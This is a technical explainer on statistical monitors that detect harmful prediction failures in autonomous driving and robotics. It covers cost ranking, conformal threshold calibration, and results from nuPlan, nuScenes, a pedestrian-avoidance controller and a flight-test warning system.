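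A designer can control both errors by leaving a gap between the costs that should cause an alarm and the costs that should not. Suppose the alarm should sound when q ≤ 0.01 and stay silent when q ≥ 0.10, with either response acceptable in between. With M = 61 and n = 2, the chance of missing a cost with q ≤ 0.01 is at most 2.3%, and the chance of an alarm for a cost with q ≥ 0.10 is at most 4.9%. This takes two more samples than the 59-sample detector. Some settings of the detector also had low rates of both errors in the driving tests by Farid and colleagues, where people labelled the harmful mispredictions by eye.

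### The nominal alarm rate and the rank p-value

A designer also needs to know how often the alarm will sound when nothing is wrong. The theorem's bounds don't give this rate, because they treat the observed cost as fixed. Calculating it requires an assumption about where observed costs come from.

Suppose that the observed cost is itself a draw from the predicted distribution, independent of the samples. This is what would happen if the predictor were right, the sensors were exact and the car followed its plan. The observed cost and the M samples are then M + 1 draws from the same source. Any of them is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest and so on, so the number of samples above the observed cost is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other value up to M. The alarm sounds for n + 1 of these M + 1 values, which gives

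nominal alarm rate = (n + 1)/(M + 1).

With M = 59, that is 1/60, or 1.7%, for n = 0, and 7/60, or 11.7%, for n = 6.

Phipson and Smyth reach the same result by averaging. When the observed cost comes from the predicted distribution, q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging the binomial probability of exactly k samples above x over all those values gives

∫₀¹ C(M, k) qᵏ (1 − q)^(M−k) dq = 1/(M + 1)

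for every k from 0 to M. They stress the difference between a probability calculated for one set of observed data and the same probability averaged over all the data that might have turned up. For n = 0, the 4.85% belongs to a single cost on the boundary, and the 1.7% is an average over all the costs that a correct model would produce. Most of those costs have a q far above 0.05 and almost never cause an alarm.

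*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) uses the standard result that the fraction of a distribution lying between two ranked samples follows a Beta distribution, whatever the original distribution's shape. For the detector, the fraction of the predicted cost distribution above the threshold follows Beta(n + 1, M − n). The mean of this fraction is the nominal alarm rate, and the probability that it exceeds p is the false-positive bound. With M = 59 and n = 0, the fraction averages 1.7% but ranges from 0.09% to 4.95% in the middle 90% of draws.

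The threshold therefore moves between planning cycles even when nothing in the scene has changed. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated samples of 59 values each, in which each sample's maximum exceeded the previous one's about half the time. A borderline cost could trigger the alarm in one cycle but not in the next.

The same rule can be written using the rank p-value, (k + 1)/(M + 1), where k is again the number of sampled costs at least as high as the observed one. If there are no ties, the detector raises an alarm exactly when the p-value is at most (n + 1)/(M + 1). In the example with an observed cost of 7.0, one sample was higher, so the p-value is 2/60, or 0.033. Reporting the p-value gives the fallback more information than a yes or no and lets an engineer change the threshold later without resampling.

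The p-value can't fall below 1/(M + 1). With 59 samples the minimum is 0.017, whether the observed cost is slightly above the highest sample or a hundred times higher. This also limits how low the alarm rate can be set, because a nominal rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 samples. At two checks a second, a correct model with M = 59 and n = 0 still produces 120 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour by adding samples would take 7,199 samples at every check, so designers usually have to combine evidence from several checks instead.

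The next table shows the effect of additional samples at p = 0.05. For each M, it gives the largest n that keeps the false-positive bound at or below 5% and the smallest n that keeps the false-negative bound at or below 5%.

| Samples M | Bound kept at or below 5% | n | False-positive bound | False-negative bound | Nominal alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | False-positive | 0 | 4.85% | 95.15% | 1.7% |
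| 200 | False-positive | 4 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | False-positive | 38 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 3.9% |
| 1 | False-negative | 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 59 | False-negative | 6 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| 200 | False-negative | 15 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | False-negative | 62 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 6.3% |

A single sample is enough to meet the false-negative requirement. The detector then raises an alarm whenever the observed cost is at least as high as one random prediction, which happens in half of all checks when the model is correct. A small false-negative bound is therefore poor evidence of a good detector unless the nominal alarm rate is reported too.

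Increasing M hardly improves the bounds, since they always sum to 1, but it does improve the results for costs on either side of the boundary. With 200 samples and n = 4, an observed cost with q = 0.01 sets off the alarm 94.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for 59 samples and n = 0. Both settings keep the false-positive bound below 5%. As M grows, the nominal alarm rate approaches 5% under either requirement, because the ranked sample estimates the true 95% quantile more accurately.

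### What the guarantee covers

The false-positive bound in Farid and colleagues' theorem applies to the probability that the alarm sounds and the cost is normal. In explaining the theorem, they describe it as a bound on the probability that the cost is normal given that the alarm has sounded. They write that if the detector raises an alarm, the observed cost lies in the worst fraction p with probability at least 1 minus the false-positive bound. For M = 59 and n = 0, that would make at least 95.15% of alarms correct, which the theorem doesn't imply.

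Suppose, for example, that a predictor's costs are usually too low and every observed cost has q = 0.06. None of these costs is a 5% anomaly. The alarm sounds at each check with probability 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6%, which is within the theorem's bound of 4.85%, but every alarm is false.

The share of correct alarms depends on the costs the car encounters. If the observed costs come from the predicted distribution, q is uniform, and a calculation like the one by Phipson and Smyth gives the share of alarms triggered by costs outside the worst 5%. For n = 0 this share is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the explanation happens to hold. For n = 6 it is 57%. The monitor then raises an alarm in 11.7% of checks, but only 5% of checks contain an anomaly, so most alarms must be false.

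Stated accurately, the claim is that if the observed cost is not in the worst 5% of the predicted distribution, unlucky sampling has at most a 4.85% chance of setting off the alarm. Similarly, the 2.7% bound for n = 6 limits the chance that the detector misses a given anomaly. It doesn't mean that 97.3% of silent checks are free of anomalies.

The theorem holds for any predictor, so it also doesn't guarantee that the predictor is accurate. For example, a predictor that forecasts that every vehicle will stand still would often give low costs. The observed costs would be higher, and the detector would correctly flag them as being in the worst 5% of the predicted distribution, even though that distribution is useless. When the detector flagged every scene for Nakamura and colleagues, this was consistent with the theorem, which doesn't limit how often anomalies can occur.

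A vague predictor causes the opposite problem. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that the hatchback drives into the car, whatever the car does. If that happens, at least about 10% of the predicted costs are as bad as the observed one, so the crash isn't a 5% anomaly. A detector with n = 0 will almost certainly raise no alarm, which is correct by the theorem's definition. To get alarms at a chosen rate from an imperfect predictor, an engineer has to set the threshold using recorded normal runs.

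### Assumptions about the samples, the cost and the car

The theorem assumes M independent draws from the predicted distribution. A predictor's samples may instead be near-copies of one another, for example if it draws from a few typical manoeuvres and adds little variation to each. If 59 futures are copies of 10 independent ones, the false-positive bound for n = 0 rises from 4.85% to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the nominal alarm rate rises from 1.7% to 9.1%. Some software selects a varied set of futures so that the planner accounts for unlikely events. This makes extreme costs too common among the samples, which raises the threshold and leads to more misses. If a predictor returns a few futures with a probability attached to each, the detector has to sample according to those probabilities rather than count each future once.

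Reusing the planner's samples also biases the comparison. The planner chose its plan because it had low costs on those samples, so the sampled costs tend to be lower than fresh ones would be. If two plans have independent costs with the same distribution, for example, a planner might score each on one sampled future and pick the plan with the lower cost. The observed cost would then exceed a fresh sample half the time, but it would exceed the sample used to select the plan two-thirds of the time. The bias should be smaller with many samples, because each future has less influence on which plan is chosen. Scoring the chosen plan again on new samples removes the bias but requires running the predictor more.

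The theorem assumes the observed cost is known exactly, but the car can only estimate it from its sensors. The predicted costs reflect uncertainty about how others will move, but may not account for sensor error. Leaving it out matters most when the predictor is confident. If all 59 predicted costs are almost identical, and measurement error is larger than their spread and equally likely to raise or lower the cost, the observed cost will exceed every sample nearly half the time, even though the prediction was right.

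The comparison also requires the car to follow the plan whose costs the detector stored. A car that replans twice a second carries out only the first half-second of each plan, so a threshold for three seconds ahead may belong to a plan the car dropped several cycles ago. This can cause false alarms. In the cost function of Farid and colleagues, only two of the seven terms, time to collision and distance to other road users, depend on the forecasts. The other five, which include comfort, speed and distance to the goal, depend on the car's own motion, so they add the same amount to all M predicted costs for a given plan. If the car brakes for a reason unrelated to the hatchback, those five terms change, and the observed cost may rise above every sample even though the hatchback did what the predictor expected.

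Checking only the first step of each plan avoids most false alarms caused by changes of plan, but it discards most of the forecast, and little can go wrong in the half second that remains. Another option is to store the sampled futures of the other road users and later score the car's actual path against them. The predicted and observed costs then refer to the same path, so a change of plan no longer sets off the alarm. This requires another evaluation of the cost function, and it assumes that the other drivers would have behaved the same way whichever path the car took. That assumption is reasonable for a vehicle 100 metres ahead but much less so for one merging into the same gap.

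## How well cost ranking detected prediction failures in driving data

Farid and colleagues tested the cost-ranking detector on nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving with a simulator in which other vehicles can react to the car. The predictor was Trajectron++, a 2020 neural network that forecasts each road user's position from its own and its neighbours' recent movements. The planner planned 2 seconds ahead and chose the plan with the lowest cost from 3,375 candidates.

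The test covered 260 scenarios containing 2,568 prediction horizons. Farid and colleagues labelled each horizon by hand, using plots of the predicted and actual trajectories. They ignored the planner's costs and the predictor's likelihoods so that the labels wouldn't favour any detector. In one harmful misprediction, vehicles that were predicted to slow or stop came very close to the car. In a harmless one, vehicles were predicted to turn into the car's lane but never did. Only 3.5% of the horizons, about 90, contained a harmful misprediction.

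### Results for six detectors

The experiment compared cost ranking with five other detectors. Two were statistical tests that used the same predicted costs to detect deteriorating rewards. A likelihood detector raised an alarm when a road user within 10 metres went somewhere the predictor had given a low probability. A time-to-collision detector assumed that everyone would keep their current speed and heading. A reachability detector checked whether another road user could cause a collision without exceeding fixed limits on acceleration and steering.

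In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of horizons without a labelled failure that set off an alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of labelled failures that set off no alarm. Both are measured at the threshold where their sum is lowest.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ranking | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
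| Uniform degradation test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The three detectors that use predicted costs did best. The likelihood detector measures prediction error but not whether the error matters for harm, and time to collision and reachability measure danger without considering the forecast. Cost ranking beat the partial degradation test by only 0.014, so the results are stronger evidence for using predicted costs than for comparing them the way cost ranking does.

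The error rates are probably optimistic, because Farid and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure it. The 7.9% false-negative rate is also imprecise, because it represents roughly seven misses in about 90 failures. Chance alone makes a true rate anywhere from 4% to 15% plausible, and the uncertainty is larger still because horizons from the same scenario resemble each other. The shortage of failures makes the false-negative rate noisier without biasing it, since each error rate is a share of its own class of horizons. Farid and colleagues suggest instead that the shortage pushes false-negative rates up and false-positive rates down.

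In the typical misses that Farid and colleagues show, the forecast was wrong but spread widely enough that the observed cost stayed within the predicted range. In typical false alarms, other road users were very close and the forecast was narrow, so a small deviation in otherwise normal driving pushed the cost above the predicted range.

### Settings chosen from theory alone

Farid and colleagues also tested the two versions of the detector calibrated without data, using p = 0.05. The version with its false-positive bound below 5% had a false-positive rate of 3.4% and a false-negative rate of 28.8%. The version with its false-negative bound below 5% had a false-positive rate of 4.2% and a false-negative rate of 13.9%, so it missed failures far more often than the bound seemed to allow.

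A person labelled mispredictions as failures if they looked harmful, whether or not their costs fell in the worst 5% of the predicted distribution. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the worst 35% of predicted costs. Many labelled failures therefore had fairly ordinary costs under the predicted distribution, and a detector that flagged only the worst 5% was bound to miss some of them. The 3.4% also doesn't confirm the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover horizons that a person labelled as normal.

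The 35% figure also suggests that the predicted costs were too high. If the predicted distributions had been accurate, the observed cost would have been among the worst 35% of predicted costs in about 35% of checks, and at least that share of horizons would have set off an alarm. By the published rates, only about 11% did. The forecasts may have been too widely spread, or the simulated drivers may have given way to the car more than the predictor expected. With a more accurate predictor, the same threshold could raise an alarm in a third of checks, so engineers shouldn't copy it to another system. Farid and colleagues suggest finding the right quantile from a small dataset, which gives up the advantage of needing no data.

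They also combined cost ranking, the two degradation tests and the reachability detector, each with a setting chosen in advance. The combined detector raised an alarm whenever any of the four did, and it had a false-positive rate of 15.2% and a false-negative rate of 8.7%. Both rates are worse than those of cost ranking alone at its best threshold, although finding that threshold required the labels.

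### How many alarms were correct

Most alarms were false even with error rates below 10%, because failures were rare. At the best threshold, cost ranking caught about 83 of the 90 failures, but it also raised false alarms in 208 (8.4%) of the 2,478 other horizons. Only about 28% of the 291 alarms were therefore correct, and the share would be lower on roads where failures are rarer. The next table repeats the calculation for the other settings.

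| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 83 | 208 | 7 | 28% |
| False-negative bound below 5% | 77 | 104 | 13 | 43% |
| False-positive bound below 5% | 64 | 84 | 26 | 43% |
| Any of four detectors | 82 | 377 | 8 | 18% |
| All four detectors | 35 | 37 | 55 | 48% |

Calling the threshold "best" assumes that a percentage point of false positives matters as much as a percentage point of false negatives. Switching to the version with the bounded false-negative rate halves the false alarms but misses about six more failures. That might be a good trade if the fallback brakes hard but a poor one if it only increases the following distance.

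### Searching recorded drives for failures

Farid and colleagues also used the detectors to search recordings of human driving for scenes that might help improve a predictor. They took 375 scenarios from nuPlan and 152 from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, which together contained 3,890 horizons and no collisions. A human driver's cost function is unknown, so they used a weighted sum of time to collision and distance to other road users instead.

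The two versions of cost ranking flagged 5.4% and 6.4% of the horizons, and the degradation tests flagged similar shares. Reachability flagged 8.8%, time to collision 17.4% and likelihood 58.5%. An engineer would review about 210 horizons at the 5.4% rate and nearly 2,300 with the likelihood detector. In one scene that cost ranking flagged and reachability did not, the predictor predicted that a pedestrian at a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car.

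This study had no labels, so it can't show how many interesting scenes each detector missed. The percentages also depend on the thresholds, and a stricter likelihood threshold would have flagged fewer horizons. The judgement that cost ranking picked out more useful scenes comes from Farid and colleagues' own inspection.

### Regret and unavoidable costs

Cost ranking can raise an alarm even when the planner couldn't have done better. Suppose the hatchback cuts in against the forecast while lorries block every other way out. Braking hard may be the best option even with a perfect forecast, but the unexpectedly high cost still triggers an alarm. Cost ranking can also miss a mistake. If the predictor wrongly forecasts a cut-in and the car slows down unnecessarily, the observed cost may be no higher than predicted.

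Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose regret as the criterion. Let R(a, h) be the reward of plan a given h, the movements that other road users actually made, and let â be the plan the car carried out. Then

regret = maxₐ R(a, h) − R(â, h).

Regret is close to zero for the car with no way out and positive for the car that slowed down needlessly.

Differences in reward can be hard to compare between scenes. In one example from Nakamura and colleagues, the car wrongly expects a stopped truck to pull away, changes lane and collides. In another, it swerves at a junction to avoid traffic. The regrets are almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7, although the collision is clearly the worse decision. Nakamura and colleagues therefore give each plan a probability proportional to exp(R(a, h)) and compare probabilities instead of rewards. The difference is then 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.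 The change had little effect on which of their 96 simulated scenes ranked as the worst, since the lists produced by the two methods overlapped by 95%. Its main advantage may be that it also works for planners that assign probabilities to plans but have no explicit reward.

To test whether high-regret scenes were informative, they retrained part of the predictor on different sets of scenes and measured the total cost of collisions in held-out high-regret scenes. The cost was 10.8 before retraining. It fell to 3.8 after training on the 20 scenes with the highest regret, 7.2 with 20 random scenes, and 7.5 with the 20 lowest-regret scenes. Training on all 76 available scenes reduced it to 1.2. Regret therefore seems to be a good way to choose a small training set, but the test used only three held-out scenes.

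Regret is harder to use while the car is driving because it requires the actual movements of other road users over the whole horizon, and the software has to score every candidate plan again. Nakamura and colleagues calculate it afterwards from logs. Cost ranking is more practical for deciding when to intervene because it can raise an alarm at the first bad time step, and a fallback has to deal with unexpected danger whether or not the planner was at fault. Regret is the better measure for deciding which errors to correct.

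The same study, in which cost ranking flagged every scene, used Agentformer, a predictor from 2021. The result is hard to interpret because the comparison used a yes-or-no label for each 20-second scene. If a single alarm was enough to flag a scene, cost ranking would have flagged most scenes even with a correct predictor, since 40 independent checks at a 5% alarm rate produce at least one alarm 87% of the time. A threshold set on normal simulated runs might have separated the scenes better, but the study didn't test one. The two studies don't show how well cost ranking works with current predictors.

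### REDOUBT: checking the scene and the plan

Newer monitors for driving check other quantities. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) monitored four learned planners on nuPlan with two checks and treated a situation as safe only if it passed both.

The input check estimates how typical a scene is of the training data. A network learns to transform a simple probability distribution into the distribution of the planner's internal representations of training scenes. Running the transformation backwards on a new scene gives its probability density, and the check treats scenes with low density as unfamiliar. The output check is a network that predicts whether the chosen path will lead to an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area. It learned from the distances between planned paths and obstacles, because the training data had no labels for these violations. Both checks also use the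 planner's confidence in its candidate plans.

The more common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types makes up 95% of the data. Wang and colleagues treated these types as in-distribution and the rest as OOD. In simulations with reactive traffic, the input check had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best existing method. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution scenes, it also accepted 61% of OOD scenes. The output check had an AUROC of 0.76 for collisions and 0.79 for leaving the drivable area. At a threshold that caught 95% of at-fault collisions, it also flagged 58% of collision-free cases.

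These figures are lower than cost ranking's 0.946, but the output check has a harder task because it predicts a failure before the car carries out the plan, while cost ranking uses the outcome. The two tests also define failure differently.

With both checks, REDOUBT flagged 90.5% of potentially unsafe situations, while two simpler methods flagged 55.3% and 65.7%. However, Wang and colleagues counted every rare scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner committed no violation. Rare scenes without a violation contributed 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, and familiar scenes with a violation contributed only 1.2. For a monitor of task-relevant shift, alarms in rare scenes that the planner handles well would be false alarms. The 90.5% also has to be read alongside a false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything would score 100%.

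### Checking plans against reachable positions

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set*, check whether the car's plan enters any region that another vehicle could plausibly occupy at the same moment. A worst-case calculation makes these regions very large because it includes possibilities such as a vehicle stopped at a red light accelerating through the junction. Chakraborty and colleagues instead find the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the predictor's probability, then use recorded data to enlarge it so that it covers the vehicle's true position at a target rate. An optional filter compares recent forecasts with what happened and enlarges the regions further when the forecasts are inaccurate. Another version switches to worst-case regions based on the predictor's estimates of how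 the vehicle might steer and accelerate.

The predictor was trained on nuScenes data from Singapore, and the monitor was tested on data from Singapore and Boston. Since the recordings contain no collisions, unsafe plans were created by altering the car's path and timing so that it collided with another vehicle. In the table, a false positive is an alarm about a safe plan, and a false negative is an unsafe plan that raises no alarm.

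| Regions | Singapore: false positives | Singapore: false negatives | Boston: false positives | Boston: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own 99% region | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 51.9% |
| Calibrated | 8.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| Calibrated, with filter | 15.6% | 0% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Calibrated, with switch to predictor-based worst case | 13.4% | 0% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Full worst case | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

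Without calibration, the predictor was badly overconfident, and the change of city made it miss more than half of the unsafe plans. Calibration removed most of the misses in both cities. The filter helped in Boston, but it also caused more false alarms. The smaller differences are uncertain because the test data seem to have included few unsafe plans. All the published false-negative rates are multiples of 1/33 in Singapore and 1/54 in Boston, which suggests about 33 and 54 unsafe plans. A change from 3.0% to 0% in Singapore would then be a difference of one plan.

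This monitor checks whether a plan is dangerous, so it can raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. It doesn't need a cost function, but it doesn't account for problems other than collisions, such as discomfort or lost progress. The calibrated regions took 0.022 seconds to compute, fast enough for a car that replans twice a second, while the version that switches to the predictor-based worst case took 0.21 seconds. In both cities, the calibrated regions contained about 90% of the true trajectories, short of the 95% target that Chakraborty and colleagues set.

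## Calibrating the alarm threshold on normal runs

Drawing more futures gives a more precise estimate of the predictor's 95% quantile, but it can't correct a predictor whose distribution is wrong. Suppose costs in normal traffic follow a bell curve, and the predictor gets the average right but gives half the true standard deviation. Its 95% quantile is then only 0.82 true standard deviations above the average, so 20.5% of costs in normal traffic exceed it. Drawing more samples would bring the alarm rate closer to 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

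An engineer can correct the alarm rate without fixing the predictor. In conformal calibration, the engineer records the monitor's highest score in each normal run, ranks these scores, and uses the ranking to set the threshold.

### From normal runs to a threshold

1. Choose the length of an episode, say 20 seconds, and a score for each check. One option is the observed cost minus the average predicted cost, divided by the standard deviation of the predicted costs.
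2. Run the planner through k normal episodes with the alarm switched off. These have to be episodes that nobody used to train the predictor, because its errors on training data are usually smaller.
3. Keep the highest score from each episode.
4. Choose α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm per episode. Sort the k scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold h, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
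5. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as a score exceeds h.

The rank p-value is a poor score for setting the threshold because it takes so few values. With 59 sampled futures and 40 independent checks, about half of all normal episodes would contain at least one cost above every sample, even with a correct predictor. Those episodes would all tie for the worst possible score, so the threshold would equal that score and the alarm could never sound.

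### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the k calibration scores and the new run's score are exchangeable, meaning they are equally probable in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this assumption.

Put all k + 1 scores in one sorted list and suppose there are no ties. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the k + 1 positions. It exceeds h exactly when at least r calibration scores lie below it, which puts it at position r + 1 or higher. There are k + 1 − r such positions, so

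P(false alarm) = (k + 1 − r)/(k + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality follows from r ≥ (k + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

The proof does not depend on the predictor's accuracy or the shape of the cost distribution. The guarantee also holds when the alarm triggers a fallback, since a run with the fallback connected is identical to one without it until the first alarm. If the fallback later returns control to the planner, the guarantee does not cover any further alarms in that run.

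Exchangeability can fail even in ordinary use. Runs recorded in summer aren't exchangeable with a run in winter, and a software update that changes how the planner drives also changes the scores. The engineer then has to collect new runs and calibrate again.

### How many normal runs are enough

For α = 0.05, calibration needs at least 19 runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score. With 18, the threshold would be the 19th-lowest score, which doesn't exist. With 100, the threshold is the 96th-lowest score, and the average false-alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%.

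That average is taken over both the new run and the choice of calibration runs. An engineer calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so the monitor's actual false-alarm rate depends on which calibration runs were used. If the runs are independent, this rate follows a Beta(k + 1 − r, r) distribution. For 100 calibration runs, its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, and 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%.

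| Normal runs | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 100 | 96th score | 4.95% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st score | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, checked the Beta formula on synthetic pedestrian paths. They calibrated 3,000 times, each time on a fresh set of 100 paths, and measured the false-alarm rate on 150 further paths. The spread of rates closely matched the formula.

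A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% can set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. With 100 runs, this means using the 99th-lowest score instead of the 96th. The average false-alarm rate falls to 2%, but the monitor becomes less sensitive.

### One score per run

Scores from neighbouring time steps are similar, so they aren't exchangeable with a score from a new run. Ten runs of 100 steps give 1,000 scores, but if one run contains a traffic jam, its 100 scores are all high for the same reason. The 1,000 scores therefore represent the variety of traffic little better than ten scores would, one from each run.

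Contreras and colleagues avoid the dependence between steps of the same run by drawing one random time step from each calibration run. Their guarantee then covers a random time step of a new run, which is much weaker than covering the whole run. In a test on nuScenes, they used the spread of Trajectron++'s forecasts for a pedestrian as the score and set the false-alarm rate at about 4% per step. The score exceeded the threshold at least once in 869 of 6,230 normal trajectories, or 13.9%. If steps were independent, 81% of the longest trajectories, which had 41 steps, would have contained a false alarm. The overall rate was lower partly because many trajectories were shorter, and probably also because high scores cluster in a minority of trajectories.

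Calibrating the threshold on the highest score from each episode gives a guarantee for the whole episode. With 20-second episodes, α = 0.05 means an average of nine false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour requires α = 1/180 and at least 179 normal runs. Even then, an unlucky set of 179 runs could leave the rate at three an hour.

If the threshold is based on the highest score and scores normally rise in one phase of the task, such as the end of a landing, that phase sets the threshold and the monitor becomes insensitive in all the others. Dividing each score by the typical score for its phase helps, provided the engineer estimates the typical scores from runs that aren't used to set the threshold.

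### Calibration does not ensure detection

The guarantee limits false alarms on runs like the calibration runs, but it sets no minimum rate for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) runs. A monitor that used a random number as its score would satisfy the guarantee while flagging only 5% of OOD runs, the same rate as for normal runs.

A bad predictor therefore makes the monitor less sensitive once the alarm rate is under control. If the predictor is accurate on motorways but badly overconfident at junctions, normal runs through junctions produce the highest scores and raise the threshold. A cut-in on the motorway then has to be extreme to trigger an alarm. Calibrating a separate threshold for each type of road solves this, but requires at least 19 normal runs per type.

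### SODA-MPC

Contreras and colleagues built a calibrated monitor into SODA-MPC, a complete driving controller. MPC stands for model predictive control, the replanning cycle that the motorway car also uses. Their car has to pass a pedestrian crossing the road.

Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions, and the controller repeats the prediction to look further ahead. The score measures how much the ten predictions disagree. It is the largest singular value of their covariance matrix, which is their variance along the direction in which they differ most. The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 calibration scores, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4/101, or about 4%, per check.

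The controller replans about five times a second. If the score is below the threshold, it keeps clear of the average predicted path. Above it, the controller ignores the prediction and keeps clear of every position the pedestrian could reach at a top speed of 4.5 metres a second. It returns to the predicted path when the score drops again, so a false alarm causes only a temporary detour or delay.

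Contreras and colleagues simulated a car starting at 10 metres a second with a pedestrian about 40 metres ahead. In the normal case, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In the "insurance fraud" case, the pedestrian followed a recorded path for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. They compared five controllers in 20 simulations each.

SODA-MPC avoided every collision and got past the pedestrian in 60% of normal runs. A controller that always relied on the ten networks got past in 70%, but collided when the pedestrian ran at the car. SPDE, an earlier method that adds a conformal safety margin around the predicted path, also collided in that case, because its margin assumes a pedestrian like those in the calibration data. A controller that always avoided every position the pedestrian could reach had no collisions, but the car consistently failed to reach its goal. With only ten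 recorded test paths, the difference between 60% and 70% is probably a single run.

The monitor raised 12 false alarms in 270 normal checks (4.4%) and detected the charging pedestrian in 210 of 230 checks. The 20 misses were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten runs, so the alarm came about half a second late. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres a second and a pedestrian running towards it close the gap by about 7 metres. The delay didn't cause a collision here, but it could if the pedestrian started nearer.

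The 91% detection rate was measured on one very visible change in behaviour, and the calibration didn't guarantee it. Safety after the alarm also depends on a correct value for the pedestrian's top speed. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious controller may be too conservative in crowds.

### Thresholds calibrated on failures

If the calibration runs are failures instead of normal runs, the same proof gives a limit on missed alarms. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrated a monitor this way for test pilots, who fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose dynamics they only partly know. The monitor is meant to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

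The calibration data come from simulations of aircraft with randomly drawn parameters, which continued until 50 runs had become unsafe. Each unsafe run contributed the readings taken 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached the limit. A linear model uses the latest three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. The score is the squared distance from that prediction to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so low scores indicate danger. To miss at most 5% of unsafe runs, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is at or below the 49th lowest of the 50 calibration scores.

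Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten datasets and tested on 500 trajectories. The share of missed failures stayed below the chosen maximum. No guarantee covers false alarms, but the monitor raised fewer than all but one of the alternatives, a simpler score that uses the predicted sideways acceleration itself. That score suits a limit that engineers can write down. The nearest-example score is meant for limits too complex to check in flight.

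The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are drawn from the same range as the simulated ones. If a control surface jams and the simulations never included a jam, the aircraft may fail in a way that resembles none of the 50 examples, and the 5% limit no longer applies.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, limit both errors at once, but they need far more data. They train a neural network to predict from recent camera images whether the robot is about to fail. Their guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomly drawn network. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

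expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

The KL divergence measures how far training moved the distribution over networks from the one chosen beforehand. A predictor with a small total error can still miss many failures. In an example from the paper, failures make up 12.5% of cases, and the predictor with the lowest error always predicts success, so it misses every failure. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate bounds for the false-positive and false-negative rates.

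The experiments used 20,000 simulated environments for a drone that flies between obstacles, half to choose the starting distribution and half to compute the bound. On a course where the drone crashed on 25.3% of flights, the bound on the total error was 12.8% and the error in simulation was 10.1%. On a harder course with hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the error was 12.5%. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor correctly predicted all 11 crashes and raised three false alarms. With only 11 crashes, this result is still compatible with a true miss rate of 20%.

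Farid and colleagues point out that a conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, while theirs holds with high probability for the engineer's actual set. They describe reducing the share of bad conformal predictors as non-trivial, but for a single threshold it is fairly easy to do by taking a score of higher rank, such as the 99th of 100.

Collecting failures is the main obstacle for this kind of monitor. If a planner fails in one run out of 1,000, recording 19 failures takes about 19,000 runs. Engineers can produce failures faster in a simulator or by damaging sensors on purpose, but then the guarantee covers those failures, and failures on the road may be different.

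### Cost bounds from simulated rollouts

Simulated rollouts can also show what trajectory costs to expect before the robot operates. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives upper bounds on several summaries of the trajectory cost from n independent rollouts. Each bound holds with confidence 1 − δ for any robot or planner.

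The value at risk at level τ is the τ-quantile of the cost. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − τ. The drone in the earlier example has a cost of 0.2 on seven flights out of eight and 1 on the eighth, when it crashes. Its mean cost of 0.3 and its value at risk of 0.2 at the 80% level don't make the crashes obvious, but its conditional value at risk of 0.7 at the same level does.

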